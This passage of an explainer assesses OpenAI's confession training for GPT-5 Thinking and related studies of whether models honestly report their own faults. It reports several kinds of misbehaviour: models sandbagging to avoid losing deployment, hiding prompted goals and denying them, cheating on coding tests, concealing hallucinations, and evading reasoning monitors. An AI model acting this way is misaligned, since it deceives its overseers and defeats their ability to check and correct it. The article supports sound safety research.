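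This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade an answer can still grade an admission adequately. It doesn't show how much the confession reward contributed, because the researchers didn't repeat the run without it. They expected that without that reward, the confessions would stay at their original accuracy or get worse. A researcher at Anthropic who had worked on similar training doubted that they would get worse and thought they might even improve.

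Word counts also suit the method unusually well because anyone can confirm an admitted miscount. A reader of Barak and colleagues' post objected that its argument fails for faults a human would struggle to notice, such as tampering with a measurement. A model could learn to report what a human would conclude from the obvious signs, and a judge would find its report that "this is fine" as hard to verify as the original answer.

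Another reader gave a similar example with numbers. Suppose the judge detects a concealed fault only 0.1% of the time but misinterprets and rejects an honest explanation of it 5% of the time. If an accepted report scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, concealment averages 0.999 and honesty averages 0.95. The OpenAI researchers replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the policy, and a heavy penalty for omissions. In this example, the penalty for a detected omission would have to exceed 49 points for honesty to score higher on average.

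### What GPT-5 Thinking confessed to

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* summarises 12 evaluations of the trained model. The evaluations covered following instructions, resisting attempts to override its rules, stating accurate facts and handling the impossible task of writing a program that ran in essentially no time. In 11 of the 12, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI's headline figure makes missed confessions look rarer than they were. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases, but that percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which it did nothing wrong. The combined results for five tests of hallucination, in which a model invents facts, show the effect of including those cases.

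| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated without confessing in 2.9% of all cases, which is about 7% of its hallucinations. The published shares add up to 95.3%, but even if every missing case were an unreported hallucination, the model would have confessed to 84% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to hallucinating in about one in five answers that contained no hallucination.

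OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. If so, few of them are deliberate concealment, but they would still mislead a user.

Other models also make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, reports how ordinary models answered questions about traits nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four such traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A high confession rate therefore means little unless researchers also measure how often the model confesses falsely.

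### Better reports or more honest ones?

The ML Safety Newsletter describes the trained model as much more likely to confess than the default one, but the researchers acknowledge that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well when simply asked.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. A judge checked whether each confession named the specific fault that the evaluation was designed to provoke. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the fault had broken an instruction, rather than that it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well.

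On a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the confessions appeared to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model accurately admitted to giving wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid a high score that would have prevented its deployment.

The Anthropic researcher questioned whether the model had become more honest at all. The evaluations encouraged misbehaviour in the main answer, but didn't clearly pressure the model to lie about it afterwards. OpenAI also found no intentional omissions before training. The reports may only have become more thorough, which is useful but doesn't show that training can make a dishonest model honest.

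A better test needs a model that lies when questioned. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, created one by giving GPT-4.1 a hidden goal in its instructions and telling it to keep the goal secret. In one task, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. When questioned, the ordinary model always denied having a hidden goal.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. It answered wrongly in half of them, but always correctly said afterwards whether its answer was true. After this training, the model admitted to nearly all of its hidden goals. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed goals and no false alarms, and the false alarm rate was at most 1%. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model still pursued the hidden goals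 about as successfully as before.

This result is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning taught the model to give the wrong answers as well as to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, the effect on later tests almost disappeared, according to the Anthropic researcher. This may be because GPT-4.1 already admitted such simple errors every time, so there was no dishonesty to correct. The hidden goals were also written in the prompt, where the model could read them. A model that learned during training to agree with users would have no such description of its habit to read.

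Anthropic's experiments support training on cases where the model would otherwise lie. Training ordinary answers to be honest raised the average honesty rate across five settings from 27% to 52%. Training the model to treat an honest-only section of its output differently did no better than simply adding that section to the honesty-trained model. A separate format is also not enough by itself. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model was prompted to write a self-report alongside its answer, and the report repeated the answer's account.

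An independent reproduction tested OpenAI's method on Qwen3-8B, using a similar word-count task and a weak judge for the main answer. A program graded the confessions by counting the words, which made the confession reward more reliable than OpenAI's. The model didn't discover the false labels by itself, so the experimenter had to ask for a word count after each sentence. After 100 training steps, its confessions were more honest, but it still used false labels in 81% of its answers.

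The confessions stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failures would count against the model's score. But when the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

In the same project, most false reports disappeared when models had to count every word before reporting, which means many of them came from not checking. In the OLMo 3 models, training on preference pairs reduced this ability to check, and RLVR increased it significantly. If that holds elsewhere, correctness training could improve confessions by helping models find their mistakes.

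### Keeping the report separate after training

A developer who discovers faults through confessions will want to train those faults away. But if the developer lowers an answer's reward whenever the model confesses, the rewards for the answer and the confession are blended again. ML Safety Newsletter warns that such training would favour dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, harmless ones.

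Penalising confessed faults can still look successful at first. In one comparison in *HACKTRACE* (2026), the model's self-report of cheating on programming tasks reduced its main reward. About 17% of its attempts passed honestly and also passed a hidden check, compared with 3 to 6% under ordinary training. But honest solutions received an average cheating score of 0.30, which lowered their reward by 0.6 points. The penalty reduced cheating in these experiments, but it also gave the model a reason to report less.

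It is safer to use confessions to find faults in the training set-up. If a model confesses to exploiting a test, for instance, the developer can fix the test and apply the new version to every answer, regardless of what the model confessed. Some pressure to conceal may remain, because a model that hides an exploit can keep using it for longer.

Even with separate rewards, confession training could affect the quality of the main answer because it changes the same parameters that produce that answer, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out. The paper instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Because training the adapter cannot change the answer, it cannot make the answer worse, but it also cannot make it more honest, as training shared parameters might.

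A model may also be honest only when it expects a grade for honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the late checkpoint of o3 broke its promises far less often (9% of the time) when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A request for a confession signals that the grader rewards honesty. This signal helps during training, but it offers less assurance if a future model can tell that nobody grades its reports after release.

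OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model answered without written reasoning, which is an advantage over monitoring that reasoning. OpenAI has since reported that models in the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitors of written reasoning when instructed to. A check that doesn't rely on readable reasoning is therefore worth developing, though a model that can evade one monitor may learn to evade another.

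### Would a model confess to sycophancy?

In its published descriptions of the tests, OpenAI mentions scheming, hacking, broken instructions and hallucinations, but not sycophancy. The method should work best when the model recognises that the user is wrong and agrees anyway. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, for example, the assistant had a table showing that a product lacked a feature, yet often claimed the product had it. In its report, the assistant could compare its claim with the table, and a judge with the same table could verify the admission.

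Some models don't disclose to the user every problem they recognise. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly all the coding agents that cheated had recognised the conflict while reasoning, but how much they disclosed varied widely by model. The agents that recognised the conflict already understood the fault they would need to confess.

A sycophantic model may not be in that position. The private-grader test by Shapira and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that a user's false belief can sway a model even when the user won't see the answer. The user's claim is still in the conversation when the model writes its confession, so it could mislead the model again.

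The closest published test of confessions measured whether a monitor could detect that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Barak and colleagues report that monitors given the confession often did worse than monitors given the written reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. They consider the test a poor match because confessions cover broken instructions, not influences. But a user's mistaken opinion is an influence, and a model swayed by it can still honestly report that it followed every instruction.

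Asking the model directly whether it is sycophantic is unlikely to help. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given only a description of a situation almost always denied that they would be sycophantic. Across all the behaviours tested, the correlation between their direct self-reports and their actual behaviour was 0.04. Confessing about a specific answer is easier, but comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion is still better evidence of sycophancy.

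The judge is another weak point. OpenAI's judge needs no correctness labels, so developers can use it on questions no verifier covers. But if the judge shares the user's misconception, it will mark an honest admission as inaccurate and reward a denial. A reference answer would prevent this, but a developer who has one can reward the correct answer directly, so confessions are most needed on questions where the judge has no reference answer to prevent this error.

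If sycophancy is rare, false confessions would also matter more there. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are sycophantic and the model confesses at the rates from the hallucination tests. It would flag about 28 of the 30 and roughly 200 of the other 970, so only about one confession in eight would be correct. If the false confession rate were 1%, about three in four would be correct. Neither rate has been measured for sycophancy.

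The user still gets the original answer, even if the confession is accurate. A product could show the confession to the user or use it to trigger a correction, but OpenAI called its 2025 version a proof of concept and doesn't appear to have announced that any released model uses confessions.
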